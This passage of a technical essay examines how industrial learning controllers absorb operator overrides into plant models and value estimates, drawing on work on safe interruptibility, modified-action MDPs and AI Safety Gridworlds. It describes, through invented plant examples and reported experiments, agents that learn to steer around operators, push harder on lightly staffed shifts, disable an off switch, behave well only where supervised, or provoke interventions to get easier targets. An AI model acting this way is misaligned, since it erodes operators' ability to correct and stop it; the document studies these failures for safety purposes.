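| A start time, duration and single value for each override | 88 overrides averaging an hour | 2,000 bits |
| Every manual adjustment of two valves | One adjustment per valve every 15 minutes, 100 possible positions | 466,000 bits |

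The last row is based on how often operators adjusted the Yokkaichi tower before it had a learning controller. A controller trained on logs of such adjustments could learn far more about operators' habits than one that is only occasionally overridden.

How much plant records reveal also depends on what the controller proposes. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* found that people overrode 35% of automatic thermostat adjustments. At that rate, each response could carry up to 0.93 bits of information, more than ten times as much as a step with a 1% chance of an override. A controller that often tried actions near an operator's limits could learn those limits much faster.

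### What a controller could do with so little

Even 2,000 bits would be enough for a simple model of a human operator. If the operator always steps in at the same pressure difference, identifying that threshold among 100 possible readings takes less than 7 bits. Modeling an inconsistent operator would take more observations.

The records could also reveal a shift's habits. If the night shift made 44 of the 88 overrides and the other two shifts made 22 each, the difference probably wouldn't be due to chance, provided the overrides were independent. But one bad night could produce several overrides, so the controller would also need to check what the plant was doing at the time. It might also be able to build a rough timetable of when operators are most vigilant, but not a reliable one for every hour of the week, because 88 overrides spread over 168 hours is only about one for every two hours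 in the timetable.

An operator's psychology is much harder to infer from these records. Among the reasons Boder lists for switching off a controller are a missing constraint and an operator's enjoyment of running the plant by hand. Two operators, each with one of these reasons, could make the same override at the same time and leave identical logs. More data would help distinguish them only if they eventually behaved differently.

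Kane and Sharma ran into this problem when they tried to infer how people think thermostats work. Some people believe that a higher setting heats a room faster, as if the thermostat were a valve. About 20% of users changed the setting more than once in a row after an initial change, which Kane and Sharma took as a sign of this belief. But they acknowledge that repeated changes could also come from people misjudging what temperature would feel comfortable. The valve theory itself came from earlier research on people, and Kane and Sharma used the thermostat data to estimate how many users held it.

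A controller that already had a detailed model of people could use overrides in a similar way. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a controller built on one might start with a good model of how a nervous beginner differs from a confident veteran. Choosing among eight types of operator takes only three bits, so a few overrides might be enough to identify the right one. The controller could then predict how that person would react to situations that had never occurred in the plant's records. The upper bound would still apply to what it learned from the overrides, but most of its model of people would have come from the human writing.

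Engineers are starting to use language models for this kind of work. In *OperAItor* (2026), an alarm system passes information to a human operator or to language-model agents, which must diagnose the underlying problem before choosing a response. The paper covers faults in a chemical process and doesn't test whether the agents can recognise an operator from a few overrides.

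## How operator actions enter a learned model of the plant

Engineers usually want a learning controller to model the plant rather than its operators. For example, they want it to learn how much the temperature rises with the steam flow or how likely a column is to flood. Operator reactions can still get into the model because somebody was controlling the plant when the records were made, or because the records contain the proposed actions instead of the executed ones.

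### Records from a plant under control

Most ordinary plant records are closed-loop data, recorded with feedback control running. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) explains that turning off the feedback in a production plant is expensive, whereas the plant collects data around the clock anyway to monitor safety and performance. Feedback makes it harder to fit a model to a system's measured inputs and outputs, a task called system identification.

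A small example shows why. Let u be the steam flow to a column and y its temperature, both measured as differences from their usual values. Suppose the column follows

y = g·u + v

where g, the gain, is the number of degrees the temperature rises per extra tonne of steam, and v is the effect of everything else, such as changes in the feed. An operator watches the temperature and sets the steam according to

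u = −k·y + w

The operator removes k tonnes of steam for every degree above normal, and w stands for moves made for any other reason, such as a production order or a test. We assume that v and w are unrelated, average zero, and have variances σv² and σw², and that the temperature responds immediately.

Solving the two equations together gives

u = (w − k·v) / (1 + g·k)

y = (g·w + v) / (1 + g·k)

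The steam flow now depends on v, because the operator was reacting to it. An engineer who ignores the operator and fits a straight line to the records will get a slope equal to the covariance of u and y divided by the variance of u. Both contain the factor 1/(1 + g·k)², which cancels and leaves

slope = (g·σw² − k·σv²) / (σw² + k²·σv²)

The table shows the result when the true gain is 2, the operator removes half a tonne per degree (k = 0.5) and σv² is 1.

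| Variance of the operator's other moves (σw²) | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.86 |
| 0 | −2 |

The model's slope of temperature against steam flow is nearly right when the operator often moves the steam for reasons unrelated to temperature, but it has the wrong sign when such moves are rare. The operator adds steam when the column is cold, so high steam flows appear in the records next to low temperatures. The model then predicts that steam cools the column, and a controller that relied on it would cut the steam to warm the column.

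In the last row, the slope is exactly −1/k. It doesn't depend on the gain, so any column would give −2 under this operator, and the "plant model" describes only the operator.

More records wouldn't help, because the formula depends on the variances, not the number of records. They would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong number. A similar problem occurs in the Linköping University exercises, which use 10,000 measurements from a system whose true behaviour is known. One standard method finds a false peak in the system's response, with a narrow uncertainty band around it. According to the solutions, this could have misled someone who didn't know the true system.

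The same problem occurs when a plant takes time to respond. Enqvist's Linköping lecture *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives a version of the slope formula that applies separately at each frequency. (The slide has a minus sign in the denominator, but his formula for the input implies a plus, which matches the formula above.) *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives that the estimated plant approaches the negative inverse of the controller when the noise is large compared with the test signal, the same limit as in the last row of the table.

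Good control also makes the estimates worse. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) calls it a known result that accuracy is poor at the frequencies where the controller performs well. In the example, 1 + g·k is 2, so the operator's reactions cancel half of any move made for other reasons before it reaches the column. Stronger reactions would cancel more.

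Enqvist also notes that closed-loop records may fit several different plants equally well. Suppose that a column's deviation from its normal temperature shrinks by 10% an hour on its own, and that each extra tonne of steam adds one degree by the next hour. The operator again removes half a tonne per degree and makes no other changes. The deviation then shrinks to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 of its size every hour. A model in which steam has no effect and the column recovers at that rate by itself would fit these records perfectly, but it would represent the operator's corrections as a property of the column.

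### How engineers remove the bias

Control engineers have studied these problems for decades and have good answers to many of them. Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) puts the common methods in a single framework and compares their behaviour. Which method works depends on what the engineer knows about the disturbances, the tests and the feedback.

In the simplest case, a delay between steam and temperature can be enough to remove the bias. If steam affects only the next temperature reading, the operator must set it before the next disturbance arrives. As long as each disturbance is unrelated to earlier ones, it is also unrelated to the steam flow, and the fitted slope approaches the true gain. But many disturbances last longer than one reading. If a cold night cools the column at both 2:00 and 3:00, the steam the operator added at 2:00 is paired with a low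 temperature at 3:00, and the bias returns.

Engineers can deal with lasting disturbances by fitting a noise model, which describes how the disturbances behave over time, alongside the plant model. *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) shows how to set up the noise model to avoid the bias. In the Linköping University exercises, a plant model with the correct structure comes out very different from the true system when fitted without a noise model, but very close to it when a suitable one is included.

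This approach, called direct, requires no knowledge of how the operator makes decisions, but its noise model must be flexible enough to describe the real disturbances. According to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026), the noise model is often inaccurate because disturbances in real systems are complex.

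Deliberate test signals are more reliable. Suppose an engineer adds random steam moves and records them as w. Since w is unrelated to v, its covariance with the temperature is g times its covariance with the steam flow. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives the true gain, however the operator behaves. The two-stage method in Enqvist's lecture similarly estimates how much of the input came from a recorded reference signal, then uses only that part to model the plant.

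The test moves have to be recorded, though. Moves an operator makes for other reasons bring the slope closer to the truth, as the table shows, but an engineer can't use them this way unless the log distinguishes them from reactions to the temperature.

Indirect methods first model the plant and the controller together, then use the controller's known formula to work out the plant. This suits a PID controller, whose formula is in the software, but nobody has an exact formula for an operator. Enqvist warns that any error in the assumed controller, such as ignoring that an actuator has reached its limit, makes the plant model less accurate.

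Meroi and colleagues apply the indirect approach to neural networks. Their model contains a copy of the controller that was running when the data were collected, and it learns the rest from an injected test signal. They prove that the learned model is stable when connected to that controller. For linear systems, the method reduces to an ordinary open-loop problem, but for nonlinear systems it leaves a smaller bias that grows with the square of the noise.

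The guarantee doesn't extend to most human operators, even if somebody could write down how they behave. It assumes that a small change in the controller's input causes at most a proportionally small change in its output. An operator who does nothing until a pressure difference reaches a limit, then cuts the steam by two tonnes, breaks this assumption.

So engineers who run tests, as Lazic and colleagues did on their cooling system, can usually keep operators out of their plant models.

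### When the log stores the proposed action

Even a plant model built from perfectly random tests can contain the operator if the log stores the wrong action. Suppose a controller proposes action a when the plant is in state s. With probability p(s,a), an operator steps in and executes another action, b, instead. If the log stores the state s, the proposal a and the next state s′, a model fitted to it will learn

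P(s′|s,a) = (1 − p(s,a)) · Pplant(s′|s,a) + p(s,a) · Σb πop(b|s) · Pplant(s′|s,b)

Pplant is the plant's true behaviour, meaning the probability of each next state after an executed action. The first half of the formula covers proposals that go through. They make up a share 1 − p(s,a) of the total, and the plant responds to a. The second half covers overrides. The operator chooses action b with probability πop(b|s), the plant responds to b, and the symbol Σb adds up the results for every b the operator might choose. The log lists all of these outcomes under a, so the model learns the average of the two halves. (An operator's choice may also depend on what the controller proposed, in which case πop would depend on a as well.)

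The override rule consists of p and πop. Both are now part of the model's transition probabilities, which a programmer would expect to depend only on physics.

For example, suppose a column is close to flooding and the controller proposes 12 tonnes of steam an hour. If the column actually gets 12 tonnes, it floods 30% of the time. The operator overrides 80% of these proposals, choosing 10 tonnes half the time, which causes flooding in 4% of cases, and 8 tonnes the other half, which never does. Flooding therefore follows 2% of overrides. The model will learn that the probability of flooding after 12 tonnes is

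0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

The operator's actions have made 12 tonnes look about four times safer than it is. The same formula explains the earlier blocked-coolant example.

The 7.6% is an accurate forecast of what happens after a proposal of 12 tonnes while this operator is on duty, but it is wrong as a description of the column. The mistake is hard to notice because the model will pass any test on new records from the same control room.

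Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe this choice more generally. They introduce the modified-action MDP, a model of sequential decisions in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. They note that an experimenter can make an intervention part of the environment's transitions by letting the learner observe the action the policy chose, before any modification, and that this changes how some learning methods respond to the intervention. This requires the intervention to depend only on the state and the action the policy chose in that state, which rules out a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

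A model fitted to the controller's chosen actions can also include the effects of translating those actions into equipment commands. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning controller that ran for a month in an occupied house. The controller chose an amount of electrical power, which the system translated into a thermostat setpoint. The paper lists mismatches between the modelled and true actions among the difficulties.

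Logging the executed action removes p and πop from the formula if the state includes everything the operator was reacting to, which it often won't. Suppose an operator hears a strange noise from a pump and cuts the steam to 8 tonnes. The controller has no microphone, so the noise isn't in its records. In those records, 8 tonnes will tend to come just before trouble with the pump, and the model may learn that low steam causes the trouble. This is the same bias as in the previous example, with the pump noise in place of v.

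### Overrides recorded as disturbances

A conventional MPC controller may not learn its plant model from operating records, but an operator's actions can still enter through the correction it makes to its imperfect predictions. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard method. The engineer adds a disturbance, d, to the plant model, and the controller predicts that d will keep its present value. After each measurement, the controller adjusts its estimate of d according to the prediction error.

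*A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes this kind of estimate as combining all unmodelled disturbances and causes of mismatch between the model and the real plant. Neither work discusses manual moves, but an override that isn't reported to the controller would also end up in the estimate.

Suppose the controller proposes 12 tonnes of steam and the operator holds the valve at 10. At 2 degrees per tonne, the column will be 4 degrees cooler than predicted. If the controller corrects half of the remaining error at each step, its estimate of the disturbance will go from 0 to −2, −3 and −3.5 degrees, approaching −4. A leak of cold air could produce the same estimates, so nobody could tell from the controller's calculations alone that the operator had intervened.

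An MPC controller acts on its disturbance estimate, so it would raise its proposed steam flow to recover the lost heat. If the operator still held the valve at 10, the gap between prediction and measurement would widen, and the estimate and the proposed flow would keep growing until they reached a limit. When the operator handed back control, the valve might jump to a much higher flow than the one the operator first rejected. Designers can prevent this by using the actual steam flow in the calculation instead of the proposed one.

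A temporary disturbance estimate fades soon after the handback, but it matters more if the controller learns from its past estimates. Son and colleagues propose such learning because the standard method is slow to catch up after setpoint changes. Their program stores the estimates the controller settled on at different setpoints. It predicts the disturbance at a new setpoint by averaging the stored estimates, giving more weight to those from similar setpoints. This improved control in their simulations. If an operator always trimmed the steam at high setpoints and the controller received no signal of it, the program would store the trimming as a mismatch between the model and the plant, and compensate for it in advance.

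Building controllers already treat human behaviour as a disturbance. People and the lights and appliances they use give off heat, which usually isn't measured. Many methods for modelling buildings ignore this heat, according to *Simultaneous identification of linear building dynamic model and disturbance using sparsity-promoting optimization* (2017), whose own method estimates a version of it together with the building model.

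Guo, Coffman and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregation and data driven identification of building thermal dynamic model*, estimate this heat by assuming that it stays constant most of the time, because people in commercial buildings tend to arrive and leave in large groups. They tested the method in a building at Oak Ridge National Laboratory where heaters imitated occupants, so they knew the true amount of heat. They report that the method worked quite well. It infers something about when people come and go, but its equations represent people only as a source of heat.

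The next step is to forecast the disturbance. Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2024), in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, note that accurate disturbance forecasts can significantly improve control. They reviewed 12 field studies of home heating and cooling. Some forecast sunshine or electricity prices, but only one forecast whether people would be home.

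Suppose an MPC controller forecasts disturbances by the time of day. On 24 of the last 30 days, an operator cut the steam by two tonnes at 6:00, before handing over to the next shift. If the disturbance estimate settled at −4 degrees on those days and at 0 on the others, the average for 6:00 is −3.2. The controller will therefore add 1.6 tonnes of steam shortly before 6:00 to cancel a disturbance that is really the operator's steam cut. On days when the operator doesn't step in, the column will end up 3.2 degrees too hot. On the other days, the controller will propose 13.6 tonnes instead of 12, and the operator will have to cut it further.

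This is a limited kind of operator prediction, because the controller treats the disturbance as something that will happen whatever it does. It can prepare for the override but can't calculate that a different proposal would avoid it. A controller that plans with the transition formula can make that calculation, because the formula contains p(s,a), which depends on the proposal.

### When operators change shift, relax or leave

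A model that includes the operator's behavior is accurate only while that behavior stays the same. In the flooding example, the model learned from an operator who overrode 80% of proposals for 12 tonnes. The table shows what would happen with other operators who chose the same replacement actions.

| Who is on duty | Proposals for 12 tonnes overridden | True probability of flooding | Model's forecast |
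|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter operator | 100% | 2% | 7.6% |
| The operator in the records | 80% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| A relaxed operator | 20% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Nobody | 0% | 30% | 7.6% |

Combining records from different shifts doesn't solve this. If half of the proposals for 12 tonnes came on the strict operator's 80% shift and half on the relaxed operator's 20% shift, the model would forecast flooding 16% of the time, which would be too high for one shift and too low for the other.

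Operators may also relax because the controller seems to be doing well, even though their overrides were preventing much of the flooding. As they step in less, the column becomes more likely to flood than the model predicts. Retraining would eventually correct the forecast, but it could take a long time, and most of the records that corrected it would be records of floods. Suppose operators overrode 80% of these proposals for a year, then 20% for a month. If the controller made the same number of proposals each month and trained on all its data, as BCOOLER at first did, its forecast would rise only from 7.6% to 8.9%.

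A change of operator can look like a change in the plant. In the straight-line example with σw² equal to 1, an operator who removes half a tonne per degree produces a fitted slope of 1.20. If a colleague removes a quarter of a tonne per degree, the slope rises to 1.65. An engineer comparing the two slopes might conclude that the column had become more sensitive to steam.

The model that attributes the operator's corrections to the column itself would fail most obviously if the operator left. Suppose the column is 10 degrees too hot and nobody adjusts the steam. The model predicts that the deviation will fall to 0.6 degrees within three hours, but it will still be 7.3 degrees. This prediction would falsely reassure a company deciding whether it could leave the column unattended overnight, because it includes the effect of corrections that nobody would be there to make.

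### How a planner can exploit absorbed behaviour

None of this requires the model to have a concept of a person. In the straight-line example, the operator's effect is part of a single number. In the transition formula, the operator's decisions are spread across the probabilities of thousands of possible next states, and no variable has to represent whether the operator is alert or even present. Someone who searched the model for a representation of the operator might reasonably conclude that it has none.

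But a planner, the part of a controller that compares the predicted results of different actions, doesn't need such a variable either. It uses whatever regularities the model contains. Suppose it must keep the risk of flooding below 10%. The true risk of 12 tonnes is 30%, but the model's forecast is 7.6%, so the planner will allow 12 tonnes. It relies on the operator as a safety device, as HOFLON's critic might, though nothing in its calculation represents the operator.

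A planner can also use absorbed behaviour to get its way more often. Suppose it wants as much steam as possible. When it proposes 12 tonnes, the operator overrides 80% of the time and applies 9 tonnes on average, so the column receives

0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.6 tonnes

If the operator overrides only 10% of proposals for 11 tonnes, with the same replacements, the column receives 10.8 tonnes on average. According to the learned model, asking for less steam produces more heat. The planner will choose 11 tonnes because the operator is less likely to step in. It is therefore steering around the operator, even though the model attributes the difference to the column.

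The result here is fairly harmless, since the operator presumably prefers 11 tonnes to 12, but it would be less so if the state included the time of day. On a night shift that overrides only 20% of proposals for 12 tonnes, the column would receive 11.4 tonnes on average. In the model, this would appear as the column responding better to steam at night. A planner might then propose 11 tonnes during the day and wait until night to propose 12. Whether it did so would depend on how heavily its reward penalized floods, because the model would also include the night shift's higher flooding risk of 24.4%.

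A controller could even separate the operator from the plant again if it had a second model that was free of operators, for example from a simulator built on design information. Suppose that model gave the true risks of 30% after 12 tonnes and 2% after the operator's usual replacements. The only override probability that would turn those into the 7.6% in the plant's records is

(30 − 7.6) / (30 − 2) = 80%

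A controller trained first in a simulator and then on logs of its own proposals would have the information to make this calculation, but ordinary training might not lead it to do so.

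## When a controller learns to avoid being overridden

A controller can learn to avoid overrides without a model of the plant. Many reinforcement learning programs build no such model and learn the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. Overrides change those rewards. Whether such a program learns to avoid overrides depends mostly on how its learning rule estimates future reward and on whether the log stores the controller's action or the operator's.

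*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Fetching boxes therefore earns less reward than the designers intended, and the robot may learn to stay indoors. The designers did not want this, because the shutdowns were not supposed to be part of the task.

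### An override as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's idea is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the program's own policy instead of an event in its surroundings. Their interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I, gives the probability that the present situation calls for an interruption, for example 1 when the operator has pressed a stop button. A cap, θ, limits how often the interruption takes effect. The interruption policy, πINT, chooses the actions while it lasts. If π is the program's own policy, the probability of executing action a in state s is

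θ · I(s) · πINT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

On a distillation column, I(s) might be 1 when the operator switches to manual, πINT might hold the steam flow at 10 tonnes an hour, and π might be a learned policy that would set it to 12.

The definition of safe interruptibility compares two returns at each moment of the program's interrupted history, both assuming no further interruptions. One is the return the program would get by following its own policy from then on, and the other is the return from the best possible policy. The program is safely interruptible if, for any I and any πINT, there is some way of raising θ towards 1 over time that still makes the gap between the two shrink to zero. (In a weaker version, only the average gap has to shrink to zero.) MIRI, the AI safety institute where Armstrong was a research associate, puts it more simply, saying that even after many interruptions,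 the program should act as though it will never be interrupted again.

This property concerns only what the program learns. The operator's override still takes effect, so the column receives 10 tonnes. But a safely interruptible controller could go on proposing 12 tonnes after a hundred overrides and meet the definition.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given the program a correct reward function, but this may not be true in some plants. Boder says one reason operators switch off a controller is that it lacks an important constraint. In that case, the operator knows something the reward function leaves out. A controller that learned nothing from those overrides would keep making the same bad proposal until an engineer noticed the pattern and added the constraint.

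### Why Q-learning ignores overrides and Sarsa doesn't

An invented example shows how the learning rule matters. Suppose a controller runs a column for two steps. If it holds the steam steady, it earns 2 at each step, or 4 in total. If it pushes the steam up, it earns 2 at the first step and the column gets hot. If it pushes again, it earns 3, unless the operator overrides it and cuts the steam, which happens with probability p and earns 0. The log stores executed actions. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

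Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods, both keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, they move the entry for the logged state and action part of the way towards a target:

target = reward just received + γ × value of what comes next

The weight on later rewards, γ, is 1 in this example. Q-learning estimates the value of what comes next using the highest entry in the table for the new state, even if a different action followed. Sarsa uses the entry for the action executed next.

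For the hot column, the entry for pushing is 3 and the entry for cutting the steam is 0. The log records an override as a cut, so overrides don't lower the entry for pushing. Q-learning therefore values the first push at 2 + 3 = 5, however often the operator intervenes. Sarsa's target is 5 when the operator doesn't intervene and 2 when the operator cuts the steam, which averages 5 − 3p, where p is the probability of a cut by the operator. When p is more than 1/3, this average is less than the 4 from holding steady, so Sarsa learns to hold.

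Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa isn't. Their counterexample for Sarsa resembles the column. The best policy is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time. Another policy, worth 1.8, never reaches the state where interruptions happen. A program that learns the value of its interrupted behaviour will choose this second policy and never be interrupted again.

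A small change fixes Sarsa. In the modified version, called Safe Sarsa, the target uses an action drawn from the program's own policy, whatever the operator did. On the column, it would use the value of pushing again even when the operator had cut the steam, so the first push would be worth 5. Deleting the interrupted episodes instead leaves a bias of its own, according to *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*.

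Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version of the property for an idealised program that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The program itself is too powerful to run on any computer. They present this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent program might resist shutdown because it lowers the program's expected reward.

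### Learning the staffing

Langlois and Everitt extend this analysis with their modified-action MDP, which adds to the usual description of a decision problem a function giving the probability of each executed action, given the state and the program's policy. This covers Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, a narrowed limit that removes some of the available actions, and a worn valve that no longer moves as commanded. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), which studies drone policies with a memory, calls the modified-action MDP the closest formal description of the overrides it considers.

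Langlois and Everitt use the model to compare four kinds of learner. Two are versions of Sarsa, because it is unclear which next action Sarsa's target should use when the chosen and executed actions differ. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the program's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, while Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action. The fourth kind has no such target. It tries whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, as evolution strategies do.

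Now suppose the column has several experienced operators during the day, who override the second push 60% of the time, and one busy operator at night, who overrides it 10% of the time. The controller's state includes the time of day. The table shows what each learner would do in this invented example.

| Learner | Value of what comes next | First push by day | First push at night | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
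| Q-learning | Highest value in the new state | 5 | 5 | Always pushes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Value of an action from the controller's own policy | 5 | 5 | Always pushes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Value of the executed action | 3.2 | 4.7 | Holds by day, pushes at night |
| Direct reward maximisation | None; it compares the total rewards of whole policies | 3.2 | 4.7 | Holds by day, pushes at night |

The last two learners have no concept of staff, but they have learned the staffing pattern from records that contain only times, steam flows, temperatures and rewards. They may not even need the times, since the outdoor temperature might be enough to tell day from night. Without any clue to the time of day, and with equal numbers of day and night pushes, the override rate would average 35%, which is just over 1/3, so both learners would hold day and night.

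Q-learning loses reward by ignoring the operators. During the day it keeps pushing and averages 3.2, although holding would give it 4.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, includes a similar problem in a set of small test environments. A supervisor is present in each episode with 50% probability, and the program can observe whether one is there. One tile brings a penalty only when the supervisor is present. The researchers compare this to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. Q-learning's indifference to overrides would not help here, because the penalty is part of the reward. Similarly, if a company deducted points from its controller for every override, Q-learning would learn to avoid overrides just as it learns to avoid wasting energy.

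Langlois and Everitt show that the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on whether the estimate of future reward is based on the actions the program would choose or on the actions that were executed. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to Q-learning being off-policy, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while the program follows another one, and Sarsa being on-policy, which means it learns the value of the policy it is following. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.

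Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways of avoiding overrides. A program can avoid states in which operators tend to step in, or it can choose a present action that they will let through. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to do only the first. Suppose the column is already hot when the day shift starts, and a gentler push, which operators never override, earns 1.5. Empirical Sarsa will keep proposing the full push, because every full push in its log went through and earned 3, but these proposals will earn only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average. A direct reward maximiser would compare 1.2 with 1.5 and choose the gentler push, so it would learn how hard it can push without the day shift overriding it.

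### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners on two tasks adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, the off-switch task, the program has to cross a small grid to reach a goal. On the direct route, a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode with 50% probability. The program can prevent this by taking a detour to a button that disables the off switch.

The whisky task is the same kind of problem with a different cause. A bottle of whisky lies on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the program's choice 90% of the time. To speed up learning, Langlois and Everitt used a grid of only four cells by two and biased the random actions away from the goal.

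They report the results after 10⁸ training steps, with 15 runs for each learner. (An appendix instead gives 10 runs of 10⁷ steps.)

| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No learner did what a designer would want on both tasks. Each one either took modified actions into account or ignored them, regardless of what caused the modification. The virtual Sarsa result is somewhat uncertain because individual runs switched between strategies during training on the off-switch task, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. In a further experiment, evolution strategies learned to behave well where a supervisor was checking and to exploit a flawed reward elsewhere.

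In a plant, both damaged equipment and operator overrides can prevent a controller's actions from being carried out as intended. If rapid movements can damage a valve until it sticks, engineers would want the controller to learn to treat the valve gently, but they would not want it to learn to avoid operator overrides. An engineer who uses plain Q-learning to keep the controller from learning to avoid overrides may also keep it from learning to avoid damaging its valves.

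### How logging changes what Q-learning learns

According to Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it observed the actions it chose instead of the random actions that replaced them.

The same change makes Q-learning count operator overrides. Suppose the column's log stores proposed actions instead of executed ones. When the operator cuts the steam, the resulting 0 is now recorded under the second push. That push is worth 3 × (1 − p) on average, so the first push is worth

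2 + 3 × (1 − p) = 5 − 3p

Q-learning will now hold by day and push at night, like empirical Sarsa. Unlike empirical Sarsa, it will also choose the gentler push when the column is already hot by day. The algorithm still finds the best policy for the problem in its log, but the override rule has become part of that problem, as it did in the learned plant model.

An engineer could use this to treat the two kinds of intervention differently. The log would store the controller's proposed action when a worn valve or an automatic device changed it, and the executed action when a person did. Q-learning could then learn to protect the valve without learning to avoid the operator's overrides. This requires a log that distinguishes people from devices. It is hard to know whether any plant could do this today, because published accounts of deployed systems omit even which action the systems store.

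Shutdowns complicate this further because they may leave no executed action to log. Suppose the operator switches off the controller as soon as the column gets hot, and the program treats this as the end of an episode, with no further reward. The first push then has a target of 2 with probability p and 5 otherwise. The average is again 5 − 3p, so even Q-learning with executed actions would learn to avoid the shutdown.

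An informal experiment by Möhn is consistent with this. He trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa, to balance a pole on a moving cart. In half the experiments, an interruption ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. To make the comparison fairer, he left out what happened in the uninterrupted runs after the cart passed that point. With interruptions, the cart's average position was about 0.06 units further left under Sarsa(λ) and 0.09 under Q-learning. But the positions varied much more than this, with standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.5, and Möhn wrote that he ended up with more questions than answers. The result doesn't contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, which is about interruptions that replace the program's actions and let the episode continue.

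### Where plants don't meet the conditions

The proof for Q-learning requires the program to keep trying every action in every state forever. Operators can prevent this. Suppose the day shift overrides every second push instead of 60% of them. The log will never contain a second push by day, so its table entry will keep its starting value. If that value is 0, the first push will look worth only 2, and the controller will hold by day as if it were avoiding the operators. If it is 10, the controller will keep proposing pushes forever and never learn that the second push is worth 3.

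Langlois and Everitt note that adding random exploration doesn't guarantee a solution, because operators can override the random actions too. Most plants wouldn't allow much random exploration anyway. BCOOLER explored only among promising actions that met its constraints.

Orseau and Armstrong deal with this through the cap θ. They explain that θ is the probability that the button works once somebody has pressed it, not the probability that somebody presses it. Because some presses fail, the program can try actions that people would otherwise always block. In one of their schedules, the failure rate after t steps is c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the natural logarithm and a step every five minutes, the button would still fail about 9% of the time after a year. A smaller c would make failures rarer, but the program would learn more slowly about the blocked actions. A chemical plant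 is very unlikely to accept a stop button that is designed to fail, even rarely.

Some operators provide the same exploration by accident. If they block 80% of proposals for 12 tonnes of steam, the other 20% still show what 12 tonnes does. Actions that operators or interlocks always block provide no such data, and these are probably the most dangerous ones.

The theorems also describe what happens in the limit, which a controller may take a very long time to approach. A controller that takes one step every five minutes would need about 950 years to complete the 10⁸ steps that Langlois and Everitt used for their small grids. A simulator would be much faster, but it would have to include simulated operators for the controller to learn anything about overrides.

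Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. A record of the operator cutting the steam doesn't directly change a table's entry for pushing, but a network uses the same parameters to estimate both values, so a change in the mix of training data can shift its estimates for actions that nobody overrode. Sharing parameters can also help. A network trained on the night's records might correctly estimate that a second push is worth 3 by day too, even if the day shift blocks every one.

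Leike and colleagues tested two agents that use neural networks, A2C and Rainbow, on their environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but scored poorly on the hidden safety measures in problems such as the off switch and the absent supervisor. The researchers expected this, because neither agent had a mechanism for handling such problems. Still, the tests show that good performance on the reward is no evidence of safe interruptibility.

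Another assumption is that the controller observes everything relevant about the state. Suppose a pump is failing on half of all days, and only the operator can hear it. A second push earns 4 when the pump is healthy and 0 when it is failing, an average of 2. The operator overrides 90% of pushes when the pump is failing and 10% when it is healthy. Of the pushes that go through, 90% happen when the pump is healthy, so Q-learning will value a push at 3.6. Even though the log stores the executed actions, the controller still relies on the operator's hearing. If a deaf or distracted operator took over, the controller's pushes would earn much less than it predicted.

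The theorems cover a setpoint change only if it replaces a setpoint that the program chose. A setpoint given as an instruction changes the task. MIRI treats these as separate problems. Safe interruptibility is meant to make a program indifferent to people changing its behaviour, while an earlier proposal, utility indifference, is meant to do the same for people changing its goals.

Q-learning does not prevent the second problem. Suppose a controller earns a reward for staying within a degree of its setpoint, which is easier at low temperatures, and operators lower the setpoint whenever the column comes close to flooding. If the state includes the setpoint, the controller will treat the change like any other consequence of its actions. It could then learn to bring the column close to flooding so that operators give it an easier target. The controller would still be working around the operators,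 but by seeking their intervention.

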